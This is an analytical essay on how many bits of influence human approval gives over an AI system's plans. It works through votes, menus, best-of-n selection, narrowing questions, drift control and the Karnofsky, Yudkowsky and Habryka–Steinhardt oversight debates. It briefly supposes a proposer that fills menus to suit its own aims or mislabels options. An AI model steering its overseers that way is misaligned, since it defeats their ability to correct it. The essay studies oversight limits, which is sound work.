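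Tolerating occasional mistakes saves more than one might expect. If the council will accept one wrong feature in eleven on average, the minimum for each feature is 3 − h(1/11) − (1/11)·log₂ 7, or 2.3 bits, and the total comes to 25.4. This saves 7.6 bits, although a feature takes only 3 bits to state. The proposer gains the extra because it is free to choose which features to get wrong. (Reaching this minimum with actual messages generally requires encoding many schemes together.)

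How many bits this saves depends on which details the council can safely ignore. A scheme with ten perfect embankments and one that collapses has only one feature wrong, but it may flood the town. Counting every wrong feature equally would then be a poor measure of distortion, and the council would need to reserve bits for getting that embankment right.

Rate–distortion theory also applies to the proposer's side. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies two agents with different amounts of memory. An agent with little memory lumps together situations that call for different actions. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states can distinguish 781 classes of past events, while an agent with a single state can distinguish only 289. If the classes come up equally often, the more capable agent has to send about log₂ 781 − log₂ 289, or 1.4 bits per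 step, for the other to follow its intentions. Below this rate, some distortion is unavoidable whatever code they use. When some classes are much more common than others, the required rate can be lower, by up to a factor of 19 in Nixon's simulations.

Nixon presents the human–AI version of this threshold as a minimum for the feedback people give in training. But in that version the AI system sends the information and the person receives it, so the threshold fits explanation better than approval. It suggests how much the proposer would have to tell the council for it to understand the scheme, but not how much the council has to say in return.

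## Choosing from a menu instead of judging one proposal

The town council could ask the proposer for several flood schemes and choose one or none, instead of voting on a single scheme. A *menu* like this lets one decision carry more than one bit. But each extra bit requires about twice as many schemes, all of which someone has to read.

### How much a choice can carry

With k plans on the menu, the answer A has k + 1 possible values: one for each plan and one for refusing them all. Nobody seems to have published a bound on influence for this case either, but the proof for a single vote needs only one change. The council's wishes W still affect the outcome O only through the answer, and an answer with k + 1 possible values has an entropy of at most log₂(k + 1). So

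I(W;O) ≤ I(W;A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(k + 1) bits

If the council must pick one of the k plans, the limit is log₂ k bits. Both limits assume that the proposer draws up the menu without knowing what the council wants.

A menu of one plan is the ordinary vote, which conveys at most 1 bit. Three plans allow up to 2 bits, which is the most Yudkowsky's programmers can convey if they may choose one of three designs or stop. Seven plans allow 3 bits and fifteen allow 4. The menu would need 8.6 billion flood schemes to reach 33 bits, and a council reading one every hour without a break would take just under a million years to finish.

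The choice carries the maximum information only if all the answers are equally likely. Suppose the proposer recommends one of eight schemes, and 90% of councils would follow the recommendation. If the other 10% are spread evenly over the seven remaining schemes and a refusal, the choice carries h(0.1) + 0.1 × log₂ 8, or 0.77 bits. The maximum for eight schemes and a refusal is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and a single evenly balanced yes-or-no vote carries 1 bit.

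Near-identical plans also waste space on the menu. If the eight schemes are two designs in different wording, the river can end up in only three states, counting the one where nothing gets built, and the limit falls to 1.58 bits. If all eight are the same design, the limit is 1 bit, the same as for a single proposal, even though the council has to read eight times as much.

### Bits per plan read

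| Plans on the menu | Most bits per decision | Most bits per plan read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 4.09 | 0.26 |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

Menus raise the number of bits per decision but lower the number per plan read. If the council voted separately on eight unrelated plans, it could approve any of 256 combinations, so its votes could carry up to 8 bits. If it picks at most one plan from a menu of eight, there are only nine possible results, so its choice can carry at most about 3.2 bits.

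The council could mark each scheme on the menu as acceptable or not, which would reveal up to 8 bits about its preferences. But the town will still build at most one scheme, so the extra information affects the outcome only if the proposer uses it to draw up another menu.

A single vote conveys a full bit only when approval and rejection are equally likely, so the comparison changes when good plans are rare. The editor who finds one novel in 1,000 fit to print conveys 0.01141 bits per novel when judging them one at a time. If the novels come in piles of eight and the editor may print at most one from each pile, the rate is almost the same, at 0.01137 bits per novel. A menu loses information when the chooser has to pass over a second plan they would also have accepted, and this editor hardly ever finds two good novels in one pile.

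Mistakes lower the figures for menus too. Picking the better of two research proposals, as in *TASTE*, is choosing from a menu of two with no option to refuse. An expert's answer there carries 0.22 bits, or 0.11 bits per proposal read.

A menu makes most sense when chances to decide are more limited than time to read proposals. If the council meets only once before the spring flood, it can convey more by choosing among eight schemes than by voting on one.

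### The best of k plans

Those figures measure how much the approver's wishes can affect the result. The best plan on a poor menu may still be poor, so we also need to know how much better the council's choice is than the proposer's usual work.

Suppose the proposer draws k plans independently from its base distribution and the council takes the one it likes best. Machine-learning researchers call this *best-of-n sampling* when a program scores several outputs from a language model and keeps the top one. Let u be the probability that a plan beats another random draw from the base distribution, by the council's standards. For a single random plan, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of k plans scores below u only if all k do, which has probability u^k, so its probability density is k·u^(k−1). Its divergence from the base distribution is

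D = ∫₀¹ k·u^(k−1) · ln(k·u^(k−1)) du = ln k − (k − 1)/k

The natural logarithm gives the result in *nats*, each equal to about 1.44 bits. In bits, the result is 0.28 for a menu of two, 0.92 for four, 1.74 for eight and 2.65 for sixteen. For long menus, it is about log₂ k − 1.44 bits.

The result is below log₂ k because the best of 16 random plans may not be in the top sixteenth of all plans. The chance that none of the 16 is that good is (15/16)^16, or 36%. With a menu of two, both plans come from the worse half one time in four.

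By this measure, Yudkowsky's three tries provide 0.62 bits of selection rather than 1.58. The higher figure is for picking one of the three designs in front of the programmers, while the lower one compares the best of those three with all the designs they might have drawn up.

The formula can also give the approver's influence. Suppose councils' tastes vary so much that every plan is equally likely to be the favourite, and each council must pick one plan from a menu of 16. For someone who has seen the menu, the choice carries 4 bits. But someone who knows only a council's taste can't tell which plans will be on its menu. The council's influence on what gets built, averaged over possible menus, is 2.65 bits, because the menu is drawn at random and leaves out most of the plans the council might have wanted.

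Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers on language models had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of k draws is the worse output with probability 1/2^k, so the true divergence is 1 − h(1/2^k) bits. This never exceeds 1 bit, whereas the formula gives 2.65 bits at k = 16 and keeps rising as k grows.

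The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2k(k − 1)δ nats. With 16 plans and no output more likely than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.0005 nats. Fifteen-page flood schemes easily meet this condition when compared as texts, since no two will match word for word. But a council that cares only about the river should count two schemes as one plan if they have the same effect on it. There may be few distinct effects, in which case the formula's value can be far too high.

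The council could also get the full 4 bits by reading schemes one at a time until it found one in the top sixteenth. It would read 16 on average, the same number as with the menu. The scheme it accepted would beat a fresh random one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the best of 16. However, the council would have to know in advance how good a top-sixteenth scheme is, and there would be no upper limit on how many schemes it might have to read. It would need more than 16 schemes 36% of the time, and more than 71 about 1% of the time.

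### Who fills the menu

So far the menus have been random draws. If only one plan in ten billion is good enough, a random menu of 16 has about a one in 600 million chance of including a good plan, so the proposer has to search first. If it puts exactly one good plan on a menu of 16, it has supplied 29 of the 33 bits needed to single out that plan, and the council supplies the last 4. With 1,024 plans on the menu, the proposer still supplies 23 bits, and the council has to read over 15,000 pages.

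This division of labour is central to a 2012 argument about whether superintelligent software should act or only advise. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between an *agent* and a *tool*. Both work out the best action, but an agent carries it out, while a tool shows it to a user.

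Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, could likewise show its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought a far more capable system could work the same way, listing actions and their scores for people to consider. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect a program with no goal of its own to deceive people deliberately.

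Yudkowsky replied that even Google Maps can't check every route, so it uses a search method that skips most of them. On much harder problems, no search comes close to the best possible plan, so the result depends on which plans the method can easily generate as well as on how it scores them. The user sees only the few plans the search has already selected.

A drive with 20 junctions and three ways to continue at each has about 3.5 billion possible routes, so specifying one takes 31.7 bits. A driver who picks one of three suggested routes supplies 1.6 bits, and the program supplies the other 30. Drivers are happy with this because time and distance cover nearly everything they want from a route. In easy cases like this, Yudkowsky's objection does little to weaken Karnofsky's proposal. The objection is much more serious for a cancer cure or a flood scheme, where the scores might leave out something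 vital and choosing among a few finalists is unlikely to correct the omission.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the reasons behind a suggestion. A chess program's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a system claimed that a DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people might have to trust the claim without checking it. He had also thought about what exactly is gained when a human approves an AI system's suggestion, but hadn't made much progress in stating it precisely. Counting bits gives part of the answer. A user who can pick one of 16 suggestions or refuse them all has 17 possible responses, so the choice provides at most 4.09 bits.

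Another reply considers what the list might look like. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. Its list might begin with killing everyone by plague, then by nuclear weapons, then by tiny robots, followed by many ways of lobotomising everyone. The good plans might not appear at all. If a hundred such plans fill the menu, the formula allows 6.7 bits, but every sane person would refuse them all, so the answer carries none. A list of the highest-scoring plans is likely to have this problem in a milder form, because plans that do well by the same score tend to resemble each other. (A proposer with its own aims could also fill the menu to suit itself.)

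Armstrong thought even this list would be worth having, since people could use it to correct the system and ask again. He worried more about summaries. A real plan might be a long series of payments, emails and computer commands, so people would have to choose among the system's summaries of its plans. They couldn't use a menu to pick the best style of summary, because they wouldn't know what the underlying plans were.

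Bad descriptions may not even lower the bit count. If the proposer always swapped the labels on the dams and the canal, councils that wanted dams would get a canal, and vice versa. Mutual information would be as high as with the correct labels, because the outcome would still depend completely on what the council wanted.

### Picking pictures instead of describing them

The most direct evidence on how well people do with menus comes from image generators. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) split a user's disappointment with such a model into two parts. The *producibility gap* is the difference between the best possible image for the user's purpose and the best image the model can make. The *steerability gap* is the difference between the model's best image and the one the user gets.

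To isolate the second gap, they had each model generate an image and then asked people to make the same model reproduce it. Since the model had already made the image, any shortfall had to come from the steering. The study covered ten text-to-image models. Each of 277 participants saw target images and had five attempts at each, revising the prompt after every result, for a total of 554 targets and 2,770 attempts. Other people then gave 18,550 ratings comparing the results with the targets.

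Raters found 60% of the participants' results unsatisfactory. They were very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Some of that progress required no knowledge of the target. Vafa and colleagues picked 100 of the participants' five-attempt series at random and had a language model write variations of the first prompt from each without seeing any image. They then used DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two images look, to pick the result closest to the target. With as many rewrites as the participants had, this blind method achieved 52% of their improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. Taking the closest of several blind attempts is the same as choosing from a menu filled at random, so about half of the participants' improvement could have come from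 having several pictures to choose from rather than from skilful steering.

A smaller test with five language models went no better. Sixty-two people tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline into a target version without using the target's new words. Their last attempt was closer to the target than their first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues, in *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, found that revising prompts did significantly improve the match in a similar image task. The two studies are compatible, since revision can improve the match and still leave most users dissatisfied. The details of the task may also matter a lot. Cheng, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested how far dialogue can control language and image models, and found that control was fragile and highly dependent on the experimental setting.

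Vafa and colleagues then tested a menu in a second experiment with 500 people. Everyone wrote one prompt to get a first image. Some then kept revising the prompt, while others saw two variations of their current image in each of four rounds and either chose one of them or kept the current image.

The model builds an image from a prompt and a long list of random numbers. To make a variation, the researchers' program mixed new random numbers into the list, and mixing them in more strongly changed the image more. One version of the program set the strength at random, while another had learned how strong to make it in each round from 60,000 practice sessions with a simulated user who always picked the image closest to the target. With real users, the program had no access to the target.

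| How people steered | Average gain, ordinary captions | Average gain, tile patterns | Last image closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 | 55% and 56% |
| Picking from random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 | 62% and 67% |
| Picking from learned variations | 0.053 | 0.072 | 74% and 71% |

The gains are increases in DreamSim's similarity score between the first image and the last. The last column gives the result for targets made from ordinary image captions, then for geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. Vafa and colleagues report that steering by image more than doubled the improvement from rewriting prompts, and with the learned variations it was 2.1 times as large for captions and 2.5 times for tiles. These ratios are rough because the gain from rewriting prompts is uncertain (0.025 with a standard error of 0.010). It is clearer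 that steering by image did better than how much better it did.

People did better with the menu, even though it could convey much less information. Four choices among three images carry at most 4 × log₂ 3, or 6.3 bits, while a single 50-token prompt, at 3 bits per token, can carry 150. But much of what people wrote never reached the image. In the first experiment, raters judged 54% of the opening prompts to be better descriptions of the target than of the image the model had made from them. *ArtWhisperer* (2023), which recorded over 50,000 attempts in a similar game, also found that people could reach similar images through quite different descriptions, so the differences between those descriptions had little effect on the result.

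The learned variations show most clearly how much depends on whoever fills the menu. In both versions, users made four choices among three images, with a limit of 6.3 bits, but the better suggestions increased their gains by about a third.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable by their measure, although its users would have no influence. When they restricted one model to fewer sets of random numbers, people could steer it more accurately, but it became worse at matching images from other models. A council might face the same trade-off if it were offered only schemes that it could easily tell apart.

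These results come from one small, old image model, and even the largest gain is modest on a scale where identical images score 1. The bigger difficulty in applying them to a superintelligence's plans is that the participants had the target on the screen, so they could easily see which picture was closer. The council has no correct flood scheme to compare the options with, and it might not find out which of two schemes was better until the next flood.

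## Repeated rounds of approval, and the time they take

The council can hold more meetings if one doesn't give it enough influence. If a yes puts a plan into effect and ends the process, the council would need about 8.6 billion proposals to exert 33 bits of influence. If the council instead answers yes-or-no questions about the scheme before anyone builds anything, 33 answers can be enough.

### When a yes ends the process

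Under *final approval*, the proposer puts forward one plan at a time. Each no brings another plan, and the first yes takes effect and closes the matter. Suppose the council will hear at most n proposals. The process can then end in only n + 1 ways: a yes to the first plan, a no and then a yes, and so on, down to n refusals in a row. The council's wishes affect the outcome only by deciding which of these endings occurs, so

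I(W;O) ≤ log₂(n + 1) bits

The same limit applies to a menu of n plans with an option to refuse them all. Like the earlier bounds on influence, it doesn't seem to have been published for AI approval, but counting the possible endings is enough to prove it.

A proposer cannot do better by learning from refusals, because the process ends at the first approval and every answer before that is a refusal. Its tenth proposal always follows nine refusals, whichever council it faces, so it could have written out the whole list before the first meeting. A proposer that picks some plans at random could make all its random choices beforehand, and the bound holds for every possible set of choices. The bound fails only if the proposer learns about the council's wishes in some other way, in which case it can put the likely favourites first.

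Yudkowsky's three tries are an example of final approval. If the programmers may refuse all three designs, they can convey at most 2 bits. To reach that limit, they must approve the first design with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/3 if they get that far, and the third with probability 1/2 if they get that far. This takes an average of 2.25 answers. If they instead approve each design they see with probability 1/2, they convey only 1.75 bits, because half the time they stop at the first.

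Three rounds are also worse than a menu of three for finding the best design, because the programmers have to judge each design before seeing the next. If they can't return to a rejected design, their best rule is to refuse the first and accept the next one that beats it. This finds the best of the three half the time, while a menu would let them find it every time.

For 33 bits, n has to be about 8.6 billion. If the council spends ten hours on each proposal, the whole list takes 9.8 million years. On average, the council would reach its plan about halfway through, after 4.9 million years. Leaving the list open-ended doesn't help much. If the council hears m proposals on average, it can convey at most m·h(1/m) bits, or about log₂ m + 1.44, so conveying 33 bits still takes an average of 3.2 billion proposals.

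### Approving a plan one step at a time

The proposer could instead ask about one step of a plan, carry it out if the answer is yes, and go on to the next step either way. Under this *stepwise approval*, any of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n answers can occur, so the council's influence can reach n bits. The proposer can also adapt now, because different councils give it different answers to learn from.

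The bits arrive gradually, during construction. Suppose the flood scheme consists of eleven embankments, each with eight possible heights, and the council votes once on each. Specifying one height takes 3 bits, but the first embankment is built after a single vote, so its height can reflect at most 1 bit of information about the council's wishes. The proposer can use what it learns from later votes to plan the remaining embankments, but not to change those already built.

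With stepwise approval, nobody has to write out the whole tree of contingencies, because the council judges only the steps that come up. But each step would then be a "local and by-default-inscrutable action", as Nate Soares warned in his comment under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* For example, a council asked whether to open the fourth sluice by six centimetres has little idea what it is agreeing to.

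John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI systems should ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks before approving it, so the system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. This could greatly reduce the approver's errors, but it doesn't raise the ceiling, because the approver still answers only yes or no.

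### Narrowing questions

A *narrowing question* is a yes-or-no question whose answer rules out a class of plans without putting any plan into effect. There are again 2ⁿ possible sequences of n answers, so the limit is n bits, but now all n bits can be used to make a single choice. In the game Twenty Questions, for example, twenty answers can identify one object among a million.

This method works well for the flood scheme, which has eleven features with eight possible levels each. The proposer might ask whether the north embankment should be in the upper half of its range, then which half of the remaining four levels it should be in, and then which of the last two levels it should have. With three questions per feature, the proposer finds the exact scheme after 33 questions. At ten hours per answer, this takes 330 hours, or about eight working weeks.

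| Number of answers | Final approval | Stepwise approval, over the whole plan | Narrowing questions, on one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 33 | 5.1 bits | 33 bits | 33 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

The difference arises because a "no" under final approval rules out one plan among billions, while a "no" to a well-chosen narrowing question rules out half of them.

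The council has to be able to judge half of the plans without reading them all. "The upper half of the range" of embankment heights is easy to understand, but the council may still find it hard to say whether the north embankment should be that high, because the answer depends on what happens upstream. It might want a high embankment with a dam and a low one without. A question like "Should the scheme be one that people won't regret in fifty years?" divides the plans neatly, but nobody knows how to answer it for any of them. The 33 bits are therefore easiest to get when the council's wishes can be split into features that it can judge separately.

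Final approval gains some of the same advantage if a yes can be undone. The town can try a sluice setting for a week and go back to the old one, so a yes to that setting, unlike a yes to a dam, needn't end the process.

The council can also use menus over several rounds, and picking one of k classes of plans each time conveys up to n·log₂ k bits in n rounds. With eight classes per menu, it reaches 33 bits in 11 meetings but has to consider 88 descriptions, whereas with two per menu it needs 33 meetings and 66 descriptions. Longer menus therefore reduce the number of meetings, but not the amount of reading. Under final approval they help little, because n menus of k plans have only nk + 1 possible endings. Showing eight plans at a time instead of one adds less than 3 bits.

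### When some answers are wrong

In their simplest form, narrowing questions are vulnerable to a single wrong answer. If the council mistakenly says it wants a low north embankment, every later question will be about the wrong half of the possible plans.

The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently asked how many questions it takes to find a number when one answer may be a lie. Suppose there are N possible numbers and n questions. For any one number, the answers can come out in n + 1 ways, because either all are true or there is one lie in one of n places. If the same sequence of answers could fit two numbers, the questioner couldn't tell them apart. All the sequences for all the numbers therefore have to be different, which requires

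N(n + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ

For a million numbers, the smallest n that satisfies this is 25, compared with 20 if every answer is true. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough. For the 2³³ flood schemes, one possible lie raises the number from 33 to 39. Asking every question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree, could take 67. If two answers may be wrong, the same counting argument gives a minimum of 43.

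Over 39 difficult judgments, though, one or two mistakes would be a very good record. It is more realistic to assume that each answer is wrong with some fixed probability e, independently of the others. The questioner can then use *noisy binary search*, which means giving every plan a probability, asking the question that splits the total most evenly, and adjusting the probabilities after each answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer makes the plans that fit it nine times as likely as before, relative to those that don't. No plan is ruled out, so later answers can raise the probability of a plan that an early mistake lowered.

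An answer carries at most 1 − h(e) bits, so getting 33 bits takes at least 33/(1 − h(e)) answers. The best methods come close to this number on average, but they need a few more answers if the questioner wants to be nearly certain of the result.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers needed for 33 bits, at least | Time at ten hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 330 hours |
| 10% | 62 | 620 hours |
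| 20% | 119 | 1,190 hours |
| 30% | 278 | 2,780 hours |
| 40% | 1,136 | 11,360 hours |
| 50% | No number is enough | |

Simply repeating each question is much less efficient. With a 10% error rate, asking the 33 questions three times each and taking the majority uses 99 answers, but the chance of getting all 33 right is 39%.

The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot. If the council misunderstands how silt builds up behind a dam, it will wrongly answer every question that depends on silt, and asking more such questions will only make the proposer more confident in the wrong scheme. When nobody on the council can follow a plan, such shared mistakes are probably more common than random slips.

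Under final approval, one wrong yes can be enough to end the process badly. A council that mistakenly accepts one bad plan in a million would make its first such mistake after about a million proposals on average. At ten hours per proposal, that is a little over 1,100 years into a list that takes 9.8 million years to review.

### Ten hours per plan

The ten-hour figure comes from the exchange between Oliver Habryka and Jacob Steinhardt in the comments under Raemon's 2022 post. Steinhardt had suggested taking a method for telling good plans from bad ones and connecting it to an optimizer, a program that searches for whatever scores highest. Habryka asked how this would work if the method is to spend ten hours thinking about a plan's consequences.

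If one plan in 100 million is good, he pointed out, a reviewer has to read 100 million plans to expect a single approval, which takes about 100,000 years. He couldn't see how a learning system would learn from examples that sparse. (One in 100 million corresponds to 27 bits, not the 33 that Steinhardt had mentioned. At one in ten billion, the wait is about 11 million years.)

Habryka's point is even stronger in bits. If one plan in 100 million deserves a yes, each answer carries h(10⁻⁸), or about 0.0000003 bits. A reviewer working full-time for five years can judge 1,000 plans at ten hours each. Those 1,000 answers together would carry about 0.0003 bits, because each was almost certain to be no.

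Steinhardt agreed that learning would be hard if people could only label plans good or bad and all the bad plans looked alike. In practice, he said, people would compare plans and move towards the better ones, as they did in an earlier experiment that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Comparing two bad plans can convey up to one bit, because it may not be clear beforehand which is less bad. He added that people could mark which part of a plan they object to. If a flood scheme has 20 sections, naming the worst one conveys up to 4.3 bits.

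If each comparison halved the number of remaining plans, 33 comparisons would be enough, and reading two plans for each would take 660 hours. Real comparisons convey less than one bit each. The AI safety researchers in *TASTE* conveyed about 0.22 bits per choice between two proposals with a clear favourite. At that rate, conveying 33 bits takes about 150 comparisons and 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. At the 53% agreement the researchers showed before discussion and filtering, it would take more than 12,000 comparisons and over a century of full-time work.

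Habryka replied that comparisons change the problem quite a bit and help, but perhaps not very much. He guessed that even a ranking wouldn't produce 33 bits in any reasonable time at ten hours per evaluation. He was more hopeful about detailed feedback on how a plan works, but less hopeful that people would figure out how to give it. The calculation for clear favourites suggests he was too pessimistic about ranking, at least if reviewers' mistakes are independent and someone can find comparisons that divide the candidate plans. His guess looks about right for closely matched plans.

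The two also disagreed about whether being able to recognise a solution makes it possible to find one. Habryka's clearest counterexample was reversing a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code. Anyone can quickly check whether a guess produces the right code, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. He also pointed out that it is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has had an accident, but much harder to build one that never does. He saw a similarity to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

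Steinhardt thought the comparison with P versus NP was misleading, because P versus NP is about computing time and Habryka was worried about a lack of statistical signal. He also noted that training a neural network is computationally hard in the worst case, so the same intuition would have predicted that neural networks wouldn't work. He expected only that, for most problems of the sort that come up in machine learning, people who can distinguish good answers can find them after some engineering. Habryka doubted that searching for safe plans was that sort of problem.

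Hash functions are a good model of final approval, because rejecting one guess gives no information about the next. Flood schemes are different. Moving an embankment by a metre usually changes the flooding only a little, so a judge can tell whether the change helped. It is much less clear whether this is true of hidden dangers in a superintelligence's plan, since a plan one step away from safe may be as deadly as any other unsafe plan.

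Steinhardt's main proposal is to train a model to imitate the reviewer, which separates the reviewer's influence from the selection of plans. If the model learns about the reviewer's wishes only from 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, it can receive at most 1,000 bits of information about them. But once trained, it can review ten billion plans without taking any more of the reviewer's time, which is enough to find a plan of a kind that occurs only once in ten billion.

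The imitation has to be extremely accurate for this to work, since even one false approval per million bad plans would leave the good plan among thousands of bad ones. Habryka also worried about the cost of computation. If a system finds the right answer once in a billion tries and each try costs a dollar, finding it costs a billion dollars even with a perfect judge. He expected that in most such cases nobody would get the price down to anywhere close to a dollar.

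If each answer takes ten hours and supplies one bit, one person would need five working years to supply the 1,000 bits at the bottom of Steinhardt's range and 500 to supply the 100,000 at the top. A large staff could do that much work, which fits his view that the obstacle would be cost rather than anything fundamental. But he assumed people could compare plans and give partial credit. Under final approval, 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰¹ proposals, more than any staff could read.

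### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, provides unusually large-scale evidence on what people achieve by choosing repeatedly. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site worked. It showed a user 15 pictures, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions. The user chose 1 to 14 of them as parents, and the program bred 15 new pictures by mixing and randomly altering the parents' networks. Users could publish results they liked, and anyone else could start from those.

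Random choices would have been unlikely to produce anything worth seeing. An image of 500 by 400 pixels takes 4.8 million bits to specify, and nearly all such images look like static. Picbreeder's networks exclude most of the static, but the vast majority of the images they can draw are still "uninterpretable blobs", according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Even so, by August 2010 users had made over 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 images, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes.

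Secretan and colleagues report that an average published image took 20 rounds in its final session. People using this kind of program alone usually tire after 10 to 20 rounds. But because users could build on each other's work, the average image had 151 rounds behind it, counting back through about ten earlier sessions. Picking one picture out of 15 carries up to 3.9 bits, so the average session could carry 79 bits and the image's full history about 590. (Selecting several parents at once allows up to 15 bits per round.) These are generous upper limits, since many of the 15 pictures would have looked much alike. The 590 bits also usually reflected the tastes of several people.

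More rounds didn't reliably lead to pictures that people liked better. The correlation between the total number of rounds behind an image and its average rating was only 0.088. Nearly all the top-rated images had more than 20 rounds behind them, but so did most of the others.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether such choices could produce a picture decided on beforehand. They took six images that users had already bred and tried to breed them again with the same software. A program replaced the human chooser and scored each picture by how closely its pixels matched the target. It worked with 150 pictures per round instead of 15, and each of the 20 runs per target could last up to 30,000 rounds.

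| Target | Rounds behind the original | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1, after 4,840 rounds |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The people who bred the original skull saw roughly 1,100 pictures, while each failed run evaluated up to 4.5 million. The program also received a precise score for every picture, which is far more information than a yes or no. So the failures can't have come from too little information.

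Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the score. The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users had selected for their own appeal. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards such pictures. On this view, a better measure of resemblance would make the problem worse. When they gave the program the right network structure for the simple pattern, leaving it only five numbers to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

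No person did the choosing, so this does not directly test human choice. Woolley and Stanley say that re-breeding the skull from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a human, and that users who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating, but these are observations from running the site, not measured results. Later work suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that searches which deliberately keep a variety of good pictures do better at reaching known targets. Gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's numbers at once in the direction that reduces the error, works well if the network's structure is chosen in advance.

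The number of choices guarantees little about the result, as Earle and colleagues' own experiment shows. They rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images as the users, and ran sessions of 20 rounds. The models had as many options per round as Picbreeder's human users, but their choices barely improved on chance on two measures. Their collection scored 0.614 for visual variety, against 0.612 for a baseline that chose at random, and 0.087 against 0.080 for how well the pictures covered 1,824 common objects.

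Picbreeder suggests a risk in the town council's use of Steinhardt's comparisons. If every draft has to look more like a good flood scheme than the last, the council may reject the strange drafts that would have led to the best one. A proposer that can search on its own avoids much of this problem, since it can work through the strange drafts in private and bring the council only finished schemes. The council's questions could still steer its search away from those drafts.

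### Errors that grow between answers

So far, the plan space has been fixed while the council decided. Once a plan is running, it can drift away from what the council wants, and the council's answers have to correct the drift as fast as it happens. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems such as aircraft and power stations on course, gives an exact condition for when this is possible.

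Let x be how far the system has strayed from what the approver wants. Between one answer and the next, any deviation grows by a factor a, and the system then applies a correction u based on the answers so far:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Suppose the deviation is known to lie somewhere in a range of width L. By the next answer, the range has stretched to aL. An answer with R bits can single out one of 2ᴿ equal parts of it, which leaves a range of width aL/2ᴿ. The correction can move that range so that it centres on zero, but it can't make it any narrower. The uncertainty therefore shrinks over time only if 2ᴿ is greater than a, or

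R > log₂ a bits per answer

This is the simplest case of the *data-rate theorem*. In 2004, Girish Nair and Robin Evans published a proof of a version for systems with random disturbances, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter published proofs of related results. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so such answers can't stabilize a system whose errors more than double between one answer and the next.

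Suppose the system controlling the town's sluices keeps revising its own rules and gradually changes how much farmland it will flood to protect houses. If its deviation from the council's wishes grows by 50% a year, the council needs 0.58 bits a year to keep the deviation bounded. An annual yes-or-no vote can provide that, since it carries at most one bit. If the deviation triples every year, the council needs 1.58 bits a year. With only one vote a year, the range of possible deviation grows by half annually and is 58 times as wide after a decade.

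The council can solve this by meeting more often. If the deviation triples every year, it grows by a factor of 1.73 every six months, so the council needs only 0.79 bits per half-year, which one vote can supply. In general, an approver who can only say yes or no has to answer more than once in the time it takes the errors to double. If each review takes ten hours, the approver cannot keep up with errors that double every five hours.

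The information needed to correct independent drifts adds up. If eleven embankments each deviate independently by another 10% a year, the council needs 11 × log₂ 1.1, or 1.51 bits a year, to correct them all. An annual vote supplies at most one bit, which is more than enough for any one embankment but too little for all eleven.

The more predictable the answers are, the less growth in the deviation they can contain. An approver who says yes 97% of the time conveys at most 0.19 bits per answer, which can contain growth of about 14% between answers. Mistakes lower this limit further, and by more than the average loss of information would imply. Anant Sahai and Mitter showed in 2006 that a channel can carry enough bits on average and still fail to control the typical size of the deviation, because an occasional run of errors gives the deviation time to grow.

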